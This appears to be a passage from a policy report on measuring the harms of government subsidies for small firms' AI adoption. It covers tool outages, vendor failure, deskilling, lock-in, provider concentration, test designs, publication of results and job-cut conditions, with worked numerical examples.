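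Buying the agent may have been a good decision even if it sometimes fails. If it fails on one day in 100, Marlow still answers about 32,650 calls a year, compared with 25,550 before. But the yearly total doesn't show whether the three or four bad days fell in July or in a January cold snap. To learn how firms cope on such days, an evaluator can study shocks that have already hit others, or stage a small one.

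### Losing a chatbot, a model or a cloud

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked the service in the country for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italian software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with developers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, as more people used tools that get around internet blocks.

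A later study of the same block, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 developers and found a less dramatic effect. Less experienced developers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, perhaps because its mistakes are hard for them to spot. Experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks. These results make it hard to say how much harm the block did. The block also differs from Marlow's outage, because a VPN could get around the block but could not help callers reach a phone agent that had stopped working.

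In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all access to it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used the model. The share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that named Fable 5 fell from 82 percent to under 1 percent, and three-quarters named Claude Opus 4.8, a model with lower benchmark scores. The developers did not slow down, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterward. Access to Fable 5 raised the share merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from a 1.4-point decrease to a 4.3-point increase.

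These developers had little time to become dependent on Fable 5, and they could pick another model in the same tool. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality, because authors merged their own work in 95 percent of a sample of the pull requests. Still, the case suggests that losing a model does little damage when users can switch to another within a day. Marlow can't switch unless its vendor has built the agent to run on more than one model.

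*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, who agreed to work for four days without AI chatbots. Participants put tasks off until the study ended, dropped some altogether and often underestimated how long the rest would take. Some got better help from other people than they were used to getting from the chatbot. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had fallen in those four days. Any planned test has this problem, because volunteers choose a convenient week, while real outages can happen at any time. A student can also postpone work, but a heating firm often can't, because its customers will call someone else.

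Cloud outages can disrupt many firms at once. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage disrupted businesses and government agencies worldwide (Deutscher 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*). Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, puts the number of affected users in the hundreds of thousands or more, and lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. A month earlier, a power failure at a Google Cloud data center in London hit online services across Europe, according to Netzwoche's *Störung bei Google Cloud beeinträchtigt zahlreiche Dienste in der Schweiz und Europa* (2026). These included the bank Revolut, whose customers had not chosen its cloud provider.

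These reports contain little information about what an outage costs a small firm, so a program has to collect its own figures. Haranas cites an average of $1.85 million an hour for a high-impact business outage, which is most of Marlow's yearly sales.

### A vendor disappears

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft and once worth more than $1 billion, sold apps that it built partly with AI. In May 2025 a lender seized $37 million from its accounts, leaving $5 million (Bloomberg, *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized*, 2025). It then entered insolvency proceedings. Combs (*Builder.ai blame game begins after AI start-up goes insolvent*, 2025) found its website blank except for two email addresses. The company had turned off comments on its LinkedIn post about the insolvency, but someone asked elsewhere on its page how customers would get the code for the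 apps they had paid for.

Builder.ai promised customers that they would own their source code, and also sold them hosting and maintenance. Legally owning the code is of little use to a customer if the only copy is on the vendor's servers. One LinkedIn comment isn't enough to tell how many customers lost their apps, but a subsidy program with a list of the vendor's funded customers could phone them all within a week and ask.

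A program probably could not have avoided Builder.ai by vetting vendors. Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, which can examine a company far more closely than a subsidy office can, both invested in it, and evidence that it had probably inflated its sales projections came out only later. Checking whether customers can get their data out is easier than predicting which vendor will fail.

A service can continue after its provider files for bankruptcy. The chatbot company Character.ai filed in October 2026 for Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points to computing costs that rise with every conversation. Character.ai sells to consumers, but a vendor that offers business tools at a deep discount has similar costs and less revenue to cover them.

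### Do people forget how to do the work?

Even a firm that keeps its staff may find them out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI that flags possible growths on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 procedures after. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

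The study was not randomized, and the mix of patients examined without the AI may have changed. If doctors started using the AI for patients who were more likely to have growths, detection in the remaining procedures would have fallen even without any loss of skill.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it.

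| Procedures with at least one growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Skill loss is a real possibility but has not been established. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss of skill after adjusting for differences between patients. But their figures for experienced doctors are compatible with a drop of about 5 points, close to the Polish estimate of 6, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, discusses another study that found lasting improvement with AI.

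A subsidy program can copy the Norwegian design by measuring how accurately Marlow's staff quote prices before the agent arrives, and again a year later without the agent. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 procedures per phase to detect a 5-point change. Marlow takes that many calls in a week, but the same two workers answer them, so the calls are not independent and a program would need to combine results from many firms. Marlow probably loses more skill when people leave than when those who stay get out of practice.

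### Price rises and changed conditions

A firm may know when a discount will end but be unable to do much about it. Under the British accelerator's 95 percent discount on accounting software, the price rises twentyfold when the offer ends. A firm that still does its books the old way can decline to pay. Marlow is in a weaker position because its alternative to the agent is hiring two phone workers. If the agent costs $20,000 a year and each worker $40,000, the vendor could quadruple its price before hiring became cheaper. Competition would normally keep the price below that, provided Marlow can move its data and price list to another vendor.

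Failures caused by changed conditions are harder to notice because the tool keeps running. The property company Zillow used pricing forecasts to buy and resell houses. In 2021, when its forecasts proved unreliable in a volatile market, it wrote down the value of its houses by more than $300 million, closed its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Marlow could make the same mistake on a small scale if its supplier raised the price of a pump and nobody updated the price the agent used.

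A program can cheaply test how an AI agent handles changes to a firm's records or to the underlying model. It could ask firms to change one price in their records on a Monday, have a tester start calling on Tuesday, and count the days until the agent quotes the new price. It can also repeat its test calls after each model update.

### How a subsidy creates the exposure

A firm that buys an agent with its own money can choose any vendor. Vouchers limit that choice, and free credits usually remove it. Up to 100,000 businesses will receive computing credits through the US Small Business Administration, all from Perplexity. Discounts also tend to end together, so many firms may face a price rise in the same few months.

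A grant usually lowers the price of the tool but not of a fallback. Marlow's $10,000 would help pay for the agent but not for a third phone worker or a spare booking system. If the subsidy also persuades Marlow to adopt AI earlier, the firm may cut staff before anyone knows how reliable the agent is.

To estimate how much of the exposure the program created, evaluators can compare funded firms with firms that bought AI without support. If 70 percent of funded firms use one provider but only 40 percent of the others do, the program's rules are the likely reason. If the share is 70 percent in both groups, the provider probably just sells a popular product.

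### When a vendor responds to a subsidy

Vendors can also respond by charging more and making their tools harder to switch away from. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model, without data on actual subsidies, to work out when this would happen.

In the paper's model, a developer sells access to an AI model, and a deployer, such as the maker of Marlow's phone agent, turns it into a product. The developer first sets a fee, w, for each unit of use. It also chooses the model's openness, η, meaning how easily others can inspect, adapt and integrate it. The deployer earns θ per unit of use and keeps θ − w. It decides how much work, Q, to put into adapting the model, at a cost of cQ² ÷ (1 + η), where c sets how expensive that work is. More work improves quality, which attracts more use, so Q also stands for the amount of use.

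In the second period a rival developer offers a model at a low fee. A deployer that stays with the original model has learned from using it, which divides its costs by 1 + kQ₁. Here Q₁ is first-period use and k is how much each unit of use teaches the deployer about that particular model. A deployer that switches loses this advantage but can reuse whatever the first developer made public, which divides its costs by 1 + η₁. If the two developers' terms are otherwise the same, the deployer stays when

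**kQ₁ ≥ η₁**

The developer then has three sensible strategies. In Harvest, it charges a high fee, makes the model fully open and lets the deployer leave. In Defend, it charges a high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays. In Dominate, it charges a low fee to build up use, and the resulting know-how keeps the deployer from leaving, though the model is more open than under Defend. The developer prefers Harvest when k is small, and moves to Defend and then to Dominate as k grows.

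Now the government pays the deployer s for each unit of use, so the deployer pays w − s while the developer still receives w. Use grows, and a developer that charges the high fee earns more on every extra unit. This can make a developer switch from Dominate to Defend. The table applies the equations to the values that Xu and colleagues use in their subsidy illustrations (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 0.8 or 2.5, maximum openness of 1.5, s = 0.5), with k set at 0.185.

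| | No subsidy (Dominate) | Subsidy of 0.5 (Defend) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's first-period fee | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| What the deployer pays after the subsidy | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Openness | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Use in the first period | 3.43 | 2.08 |
| Use in the second period | 8.59 | 8.13 |
| Developer's total profit | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Deployer's total profit | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Government spending | 0 | 5.1 |

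The government spends 5.1, the developer gains 2.1, the deployer loses 3.0, and total use falls by 15 percent.

The result depends heavily on k. With these values, the harmful switch happens only when k is between about 0.180 and 0.187. When k is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy instead moves the developer from Defend to Harvest, and both developers, the deployer and consumers gain, before counting what the government spent. For other values of k, the developer keeps its strategy. These ranges are narrow partly because the developer has only two fees to choose from. A real vendor can raise its price by 10 percent, so smaller responses might be much more common.

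The model also assumes that the rival's AI is equally good and that the deployer considers only current profit when deciding how much to adapt. If the deployer's experience carries over to other AI models, the harmful result can disappear. Vendors may respond less to a fixed amount, such as a $250 credit, than to a per-unit payment, because the credit runs out.

Sellers have captured part of a subsidy in other markets. Xu and colleagues cite Collinson and Ganong (2018), who found that a general increase in the value of US housing vouchers raised rents but hardly improved tenants' homes or neighborhoods.

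A program should therefore record both the full price and what the firm pays, and compare the full price with what the vendor charges unsubsidized buyers, preferably in a country without the subsidy. It should also track whether firms can still export their data and connect other products. If a program capped the price but ignored these features, firms could end up paying the same fee for a tool that is harder to replace.

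### Counting firms that would fail together

Suppose 1,000 funded firms use AI providers that each fail on 1 percent of days, independently of one another. On average, 10 firms a day (1,000 × 0.01) lose their tool, however the firms are spread among providers, but the number on a bad day depends heavily on that spread.

| How the 1,000 firms are spread | Average firms down per day | Firms down on the worst day in 100 | Concentration (H) | Effective number of providers (1 ÷ H) |
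|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm per provider | 10 | about 18 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Ten providers with 100 firms each | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 700 firms on one provider, 300 on separate ones | 10 | about 700 | 0.49 | 2 |
| All on one provider | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

If 700 firms share a provider, their AI systems all fail together on about one day in 100, or three or four times a year. Callers can try another company when one heating firm's phone agent fails, but some may not reach anyone if the agents at most of a town's heating firms fail at once.

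The concentration measure, H, comes from the variance of the number of firms down. A provider with n firms takes down either all n or none, so it contributes p(1 − p)n² to the variance, where p is its daily chance of failure. Because providers fail independently, the contributions add up. If N is the total number of firms and each provider's share is n ÷ N, the total variance is

**p(1 − p) × N² × H**

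where H is the sum of the squared shares. Economists call H the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is. In the example, the large provider contributes 0.7², or 0.49, and the 300 small ones contribute almost nothing. Dividing 1 by H gives about 2, so the number of firms down varies as much as it would if two providers split the firms equally. The program could still truthfully announce that its firms use 301 providers.

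A program can calculate H from its grant list without naming any firm. It should also publish the largest provider's share, because two providers with 500 firms each also have an H of about 0.5, but their failures affect fewer firms at a time and happen more often.

The calculation also has to cover the companies that the providers depend on. Suppose the agents at 200 of the 300 other firms run on the same cloud as the large provider. If that cloud failed, agents at 900 firms would stop working, and H for clouds would be about 0.81. A larger failure of this kind has probably happened already. In September 2026 the newsletter The Business Index reported in *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had gone down on the same day for the same reason. A program should therefore publish H separately for product vendors, model developers and cloud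 companies, and make vendors disclose whose model and cloud they use.

High concentration isn't always bad, because a large provider may be more reliable. If the provider with 700 firms failed on only 0.2 percent of days, the average number of firms without service on a given day would fall from 10 to 4.4, and all 700 would lose service together about once in 500 days. The program should publish the number of days each provider failed alongside H, so that nobody pushes firms toward smaller providers that fail more often.

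### A planned day without the tool

A program can pay a random sample of firms to work without the tool for half a day, rather than wait for an outage. The agency agrees on a month with each firm but not the date, so that the owner can't bring in extra staff. At Marlow, staff would answer the phones, but the agent would pick up any call that had waited more than two minutes, since the caller might have a gas leak. Those calls would count as lost.

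| Measure | How to collect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover | Minutes until staff make their first correct booking by hand, and until bookings reach the normal rate | Staff who know the date can prepare |
| Orders lost | Callers who have not booked within a week, compared with callers on an ordinary half-day | Weather changes demand |
| Ability to do the task by hand | Someone on duty completes a standard booking without the tool | Only the owner may know how |
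| Data export | The firm downloads its customers, bookings and prices and opens them in another program | The file may leave out call records |
| Continued use | Whether the firm still uses the tool 6 and 12 months after the subsidy ends, and at what price | Satisfied and trapped firms look alike |

The firm's own record from before adoption is the most useful comparison. If Marlow answered 35 calls in half a day before adopting the agent, its fallback has weakened if it answered 18 during the test, but it has kept most of its capacity if it answered 30. The program also needs test results from firms that do not use AI, since a flu outbreak or a broken van can lower any firm's results.

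Suppose the program tests 100 of its 1,000 firms and 30 can't take bookings by hand. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 40 percent, so the program can be fairly sure that more than 200 of its firms have no working fallback. The test will usually understate the damage from a real shock because it is short, firms know the tool is coming back, and everyone else's tools still work.

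Continued use is only informative alongside the other measures. Firms that could export their data and had a quote from another vendor, but kept the tool at full price, are probably satisfied. Firms that failed the export test and no longer have anyone to do the work may be paying because they have no choice. Firms that stop using the tool might have found it useless, switched to a better one or gone out of business, so the program should record why each firm stopped.

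### What to borrow from the rules for banks

Financial regulators already require much of this. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, consider whether they depend too much on one supplier, test important systems and plan how to leave suppliers that support critical work. European supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the whole sector, and oversee those suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named the first group, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

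British rules require banks and other large financial firms to identify the important services they provide to customers, set a limit on tolerable disruption to each, and show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Under a separate regime, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then make those suppliers run tests and report serious incidents.

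None of this would be reasonable for Pine Ledger, the bookkeeping firm with ten staff. Even DORA lightens its requirements for financial firms with fewer than ten employees and small revenues, and a disruption at one bookkeeping firm would not threaten the economy. But if several hundred funded firms relied on one provider, losing that provider might leave a region short of bookkeepers in the week tax returns are due.

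The agency and the vendors can therefore do most of the measuring. Pine Ledger would name its vendor on the grant form, and the agency would build the register and calculate H. Its owner would answer one question, based on the British approach, about how many days the firm could process invoices late before clients suffered. A vendor that served more than, say, a quarter of the funded firms would have to report its outages, show that customers can export their data and give notice before it replaced a model.

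After the Microsoft outage, International Business Times' *When the Cloud Goes Down* (2026) likewise relayed advice that businesses in general should map their dependencies, keep backups, plan for offline work and test recovery. At Pine Ledger, a half-day test for the two people who process invoices would take eight hours of staff time and cost $240 at $30 an hour. That is about 2 percent of a $10,000 grant but almost all of a $250 credit. Programs that hand out small credits should test the vendor every year and pay a few dozen of its customers to try working without it for a day.

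## Publishing the results and acting on them

Measuring harm helps nobody if the ministry doesn't publish the results. Harm figures are also easier to skew than uptake figures, because there are usually several honest ways to calculate a harm rate, and some give lower rates than others.

### What to settle before the money goes out

Pre-registration means publishing a study's measures and analysis plan before any results exist. Medical researchers have registered trials this way for about two decades.

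Suppose a program makes 500 test calls to funded firms and 500 to comparison firms. If it counts every wrong price, it finds 45 at funded firms and 30 at the others, a gap of 3 percentage points. If it counts only prices wrong by more than $20, it finds 24 and 20, a gap of 0.8 points. Both definitions are reasonable, but an agency that chooses between them after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one with the smaller gap.

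The plan should define each harmful event, name the comparison firms, state which results will require the program to act, and explain how the analysis will treat firms that close or refuse to answer. The program can still change the plan if it publishes the change, the date and the reason, and reports the results under both versions for a year.

| Part of the report | When it appears | Who signs it |
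|---|---|---|
| Measures, comparison firms, triggers and analysis plan | Before the first award | Agency and outside evaluator |
| Uptake, spending, vendors' shares and outages | Every quarter | Head of the agency |
| Test calls, complaints and reported incidents | Every quarter | Outside evaluator |
| Job losses at funded firms | Every quarter, once payroll records arrive | Outside evaluator |
| Job losses at competitors, firm survival, later earnings of workers who left | Final evaluation | Outside evaluator |

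Small firms may object to the paperwork. Some applicants to Britain's Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, particularly smaller firms, told DSIT's evaluators that applying was too much work for the money. The typical request was about £3,100 and the smallest was £43. An hour of reporting each quarter, at £30 an hour, would cost a firm £120 a year, or about 4 percent of the typical request and nearly three times the smallest.

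Most of the table requires nothing from the firm, because the evaluator makes the test calls and takes job figures from payroll records. The firm would report only a few defined incidents. The Dutch voucher and Help to Grow evaluators have shown that official records can replace questionnaires on jobs and turnover. No one has tested whether small firms would reliably report incidents.

### One page of a quarterly report

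Harbour AI Grants is an invented program that has helped 1,200 small firms buy AI agents for phone calls and bookings. It chose the firms by lottery, so the 1,200 applicants that lost can serve as comparison firms. In its fourth quarter it might publish this:

| Harm | Funded firms | Number exposed | Comparison firms | Difference (95% interval) | What the data miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callers quoted a wrong price | 45 of 500 test calls (9%) | About 3 million calls answered by AI | 30 of 500 test calls (6%) | +3 points (−0.3 to +6.3) | Final bills |
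| Phone and clerical jobs cut or left unfilled | 312 of 2,600 (12%) | 2,600 workers | 250 of 2,500 (10%) | +2 points (−0.1 to +4.1) | Hours, freelancers and the latest three months |
| Firms unable to take bookings with their usual system off | 30 of 100 tested (30%) | 1,200 firms | 10 of 100 tested (10%) | +20 points (+9 to +31) | 14 funded firms that refused the test |

If the gap in wrong prices is real, the agents misled about 90,000 more callers in the quarter than human staff would have. The interval runs from no extra callers to about 190,000, so Harbour can't call the agents safe. The interval for jobs allows for one owner deciding what happens to several workers.

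The last column lets readers test how much the refusals could change the results. The failure rate at funded firms would be 39 percent if all 14 firms that refused the booking test would have failed it, and 26 percent if all of them would have passed. Harbour should also publish how many comparison firms have bought agents with their own money, because those purchases shrink every gap in the table.

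A smaller program would have to withhold some of these counts for confidentiality. If Harbour published its national total and the figures for every region but one, anyone could find the missing figure by subtraction. It could instead combine regions or add up four quarters, as statistical offices routinely do. Adding up quarters can hide a new problem for months, so the evaluator should see the exact figures and be able to set off a trigger while the public sees only "fewer than 10".

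### How often governments evaluate and publish

Britain's National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, has repeatedly found that departments do not do this. Its report *Business support schemes* (2020) examined ten schemes run by the business department. The department had robustly evaluated one of them, and only four had measurable objectives with deadlines. It mostly tracked activity, such as the number of businesses it supported. It used nearly 1,500 measures across its 47 schemes, but only 136 appeared in more than one scheme, so it could not easily compare the schemes.

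The department argued that measurable objectives can be too rigid for schemes that support innovation, because nobody can predict what firms will invent. That argument is fair for benefits but much weaker for harms, since a program can define what counts as a wrong price without knowing what the firm will do with its AI.

The National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021) found that, of the 108 largest and most complex government projects, departments were robustly evaluating nine and had no evaluation arrangements for 77. It also found that six of 16 chief analysts, the officials in charge of departments' research, could publish findings on time only in some or a limited number of cases, and that departments had trouble getting senior officials' approval to publish.

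The government had set up an Evaluation Task Force that year to improve evaluation. The Task Force's *Progress on major project action plan* (2026) reports that every major project is required to have an evaluation, but only 34 percent had good evaluation plans in 2025, up from 8 percent in 2019. A requirement to evaluate AI subsidies would probably be ignored about as often unless someone followed it up.

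The Evaluation Task Force now runs a public Evaluation Registry, which would be a natural place to pre-register an AI program's plan. Departments have to register their plans and findings, and publish them by default. If a department repeatedly fails to register, the task force can raise this with the statistics regulator and the Treasury's spending teams, according to its *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* (2024).

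The registry opened in March 2025 and held more than 2,000 evaluations by June 2026. At launch it listed 1,281 finished evaluations and 353 planned or ongoing ones, according to the Evaluation Task Force (2025). Most of the early entries were therefore added after the results were known, too late to stop anyone from choosing a convenient measure. What Works Growth's *Learning from what works* adds that the registry will help only if officials consult it when they design policies.

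### Why the agency shouldn't sign the harm figures

If Canada's industry department published the harm figures, it would give firms reasons to hesitate and make its own adoption target harder to reach. Officials could influence the result without falsifying anything, for example by delaying a report or commissioning one more check. According to the National Audit Office, a 2019 review by a unit serving Britain's prime minister found that officials struggled to resist using evaluation to justify policies they had already chosen.

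An evaluator hired by a ministry can still deliver bad news. Ipsos's report for DSIT on the upskilling fund says plainly that demand was low and that many of the firms reached were already committed to AI training. But an evaluator usually answers only the questions in its contract, and DSIT's questions did not cover customers or lost jobs.

DSIT set aside £150,000 for evaluation, or 2 percent of the £7.4 million it planned to spend. The fund paid out so little that this came to almost 40 percent of the grants, which would make the evaluation an obvious target for savings. The agency should transfer the evaluation budget to a statistical or audit office before the first award. This would also make it harder to cancel the work midway, as the US Small Business Administration did.

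An auditor can then check each year whether the agency published what it promised. *Major Projects Performance Reporting 2025* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) is the fifth annual review of reporting on major projects in Victoria, Australia. The office's earlier reviews found the reporting inconsistent, opaque and of little use to the public. Annual audits therefore don't fix the problem quickly, but they keep Parliament informed about it.

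Vendors have a similar conflict, because they hold the records of calls, errors and cancellations and lose sales if those records look bad. The program could require them to send raw logs directly to the evaluator, which could check the logs against its own test calls. If the evaluator made 500 calls and only 460 appear in the logs, the vendors have left out about 8 percent of calls. Comparing transcripts would also show whether anyone had edited them. These checks would add little cost because the evaluator is already making test calls, but they are untested in AI subsidy programs.

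### Setting a trigger

In 2020 the National Audit Office found that some business-support schemes had no expected path that officials could use to judge whether to intervene. Officials running an AI program need to decide in advance which results will trigger an investigation and which will stop new awards.

The threshold for an investigation can be low, because investigating costs little compared with the harm. If the share of callers given a wrong price rose by one percentage point, 30,000 more of Harbour's 3 million callers would be affected each quarter. If one in four of them books and pays $30 more than expected, together they lose $225,000. A $40,000 investigation that would fix the problem is worth starting if the chance that the problem is real exceeds about 18 percent (40,000 ÷ 225,000), even counting only one quarter's losses.

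Harbour might investigate when the gap reaches 2 points for wrong prices, 3 for jobs or 10 for bookings. Stopping awards needs stronger evidence than investigating, because it denies the tool to firms that would benefit. Harbour might stop new awards when the whole interval, widened to allow for repeated checks, lies above zero.

Under those rules, the wrong prices in Harbour's table lead to an investigation, and the job losses lead to no action yet. The booking failures stop new awards for phone agents, because even the wider interval runs from about 7 to 33 points. Harbour should leave existing agents running, since switching off 1,200 at once would cause the shock it is worried about. Awards could resume once applicants show that they can take bookings by hand.

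#### What an investigation can lead to

The outside evaluator should investigate, not the staff who made the awards. It would first rule out mistakes in the test, such as an out-of-date price list in the answer key, and then look for a pattern. If one vendor's agent gave 30 of the 45 wrong prices, the vendor might get four weeks to fix it before the evaluator called again. If the agent still failed, Harbour would stop funding that product and warn the firms that use it.

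Recovering money after it has been paid out is a poor last resort. Britain paid £22.6 billion in pandemic grants to businesses, and the National Audit Office's *COVID-19 business grant schemes* (2023) estimated losses of £1.1 billion. Civil Service World reported that the business department had recovered £11.4 million, about 1 percent of the losses. A program would do better to hold money back, for example by paying a vendor 70 percent at installation and the rest after its agent passes test calls. But holding back the firm's share would shut out owners who are short of cash, as happened with matching grants in Africa.

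#### Concealment and gaming

Firms may hide problems if they fear losing their grant. Suppose Marlow Heating would have to repay its $10,000 grant if it reported that its AI agent had misquoted prices. If the program checks one firm in ten and takes back the grant from those it catches, hiding the problem costs Marlow $1,000 on average, so Marlow saves money by keeping quiet. If the program lets firms that report promptly keep their grants, reporting costs only some paperwork and a few refunds, which makes it cheaper than hiding the problem. Amnesties like this are plausible but untested in AI subsidies, and fear of publicity might still keep some owners silent.

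Once the program publishes a trigger, vendors and owners will try to stay under it by tuning an agent to the test script or moving staff to freelance contracts. The best protection is to pair measures that are hard to manipulate at the same time, such as headcount and payments to contractors. The evaluator can also keep a second script secret and use it once a year. If an agent does well on the usual script and badly on the secret one, the vendor has probably tuned it to the test. Neither method would catch everything, and no evidence shows how well they work in a program like this.

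### Would measuring harm slow adoption?

Some people will object that lotteries, checks and pauses delay useful tools. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows mathematically that if governments learn about harm only by letting people use AI, rapid adoption can be the best way to find out.

In each of the two periods in Gans's model, a planner chooses an adoption rate x between 0 and 1. Adoption brings a benefit of b per unit. With probability μ, the technology is harmful and also causes damage of d per unit. Because d is larger than b, nobody would want a technology known to be harmful. The planner discounts second-period results by a factor δ, which is below 1.

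The crucial assumption is that the planner discovers harm only through use. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals x₁, the adoption rate in that period. Full adoption would therefore show for certain whether the technology is harmful.

If the planner can reverse adoption, it drops the technology as soon as harm appears. Full adoption yields b − μd on average in the first period. In the second it yields b if the technology proved safe, which has a probability of 1 − μ, and nothing otherwise. The total is positive when

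**μ < (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb)**

Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. The planner should adopt fully as long as the chance of harm is below 39 percent. A planner who ignored learning would stop at 25 percent, where the expected damage equals the benefit. Between 25 and 39 percent, the planner should accept an expected loss now to learn.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner can't undo what it adopted in the first period, even after discovering harm, so caution is more valuable.

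| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% |

(These figures come from recalculating the model's payoffs. The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator of the formula above, and its upper limit for irreversible adoption leaves out the option of adopting nothing.)

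The advice for a subsidy program therefore depends on how easily the harm can be undone. Marlow can correct a price list in an afternoon and refund the customers it overcharged, but it can't easily rehire two experienced phone workers after dismissing them, because they may have other jobs within a month. A program could require firms to keep the affected staff for the first six months, so that a firm could go back to its old way of working if the agent turned out badly.

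The case for rapid adoption also depends on detecting the harm. In Gans's model, full adoption always reveals it. If detection is imperfect, then with the same numbers and a 30 percent chance of harm, reversible adoption is worthwhile only if the program would detect a real harm at least 47 percent of the time. A program that counts only uptake would almost never detect one, so it can't use this argument to justify rapid adoption.

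Gans compares his premise with that of the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that harm becomes apparent over time whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Under their premise, which he calls lab learning, the planner learns nothing extra from adoption, and waiting looks better when adoption is irreversible. Both kinds of learning apply to subsidized AI. Test calls can reveal wrong prices before any firm buys an agent, but only real use will show whether competitors lose jobs.

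All of this is theoretical and uses no data from any AI program. The model also leaves out the cost of measurement, which has to be low enough that firms still want to join.

### Barring funded firms from cutting jobs

In its *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026), the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), Canada's largest union, asked governments to bar organizations that receive public money for "AI developments" from cutting jobs. This condition would prevent job losses instead of measuring them. CUPE also asked for mandatory retraining of workers who lose their jobs to AI, and reported that its members were already losing work to AI in television captioning, medical transcription and hospital dispatch.

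An earlier proposal in CUPE's *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* (2025) called on Ottawa to assess, before giving firms any money, whether an AI application would eliminate jobs, reduce skills or put workers under surveillance. After the government left the job-cut ban out of its strategy, the union complained in *Liberal AI strategy puts Big Tech ahead of workers* that the plan did nothing to strengthen income support for people who lose work to AI. CUPE (2026) pressed for legal protections again this autumn at the federal labour and AI council. The law firm Torys (2026) expects that the strategy may affect how the government assesses funding recipients' use of AI at work, so the government may still impose some conditions.

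The ban protects workers from the first day, whereas a study of junior hiring might need 700 firms in each group and several years. It needs no comparison group, so it works in a program with 50 firms. It also puts the risk on the firm that chose the tool, and it gives an owner who wants the grant a reason to find other work for the phone staff.

The ban's main weakness is that a firm planning to cut jobs can turn the grant down. If Marlow's two phone workers cost $40,000 each, dismissing them saves $80,000 a year, and no owner would give that up for a single $10,000 grant. Marlow would buy the agent with its own money and dismiss them anyway. The ban would keep public money out of such purchases, which many taxpayers would welcome, but it would save few of the jobs most at risk. It would work better with large subsidies or undecided firms.

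The rule would also be hard to write. If it covered every job cut, a bookkeeping firm that lost its largest client would have to repay the grant or keep staff it had no work for, and fragile firms might not apply. If it covered only cuts caused by AI, someone would have to determine the cause, which employers often can't do themselves. A ban on dismissals would miss unfilled vacancies, shorter hours and canceled trainee posts, and no version of the rule would protect the staff of Marlow's competitors.

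Experience with other conditions suggests that enforcement would be difficult. The federation that runs Japan's equipment subsidy passed firms that had broken its wage rule, even though it had their wage ledgers. A ban may also be unnecessary where firms use the technology to grow, as most recipients of the Finnish grants did.

A narrower rule might keep much of the benefit. A program could require firms to keep staff for a year after the tool takes over their tasks, or repay part of the grant, with an exception for firms whose sales fall sharply. The program would still need monthly payroll records and a list of the affected workers from the day the firm applied.
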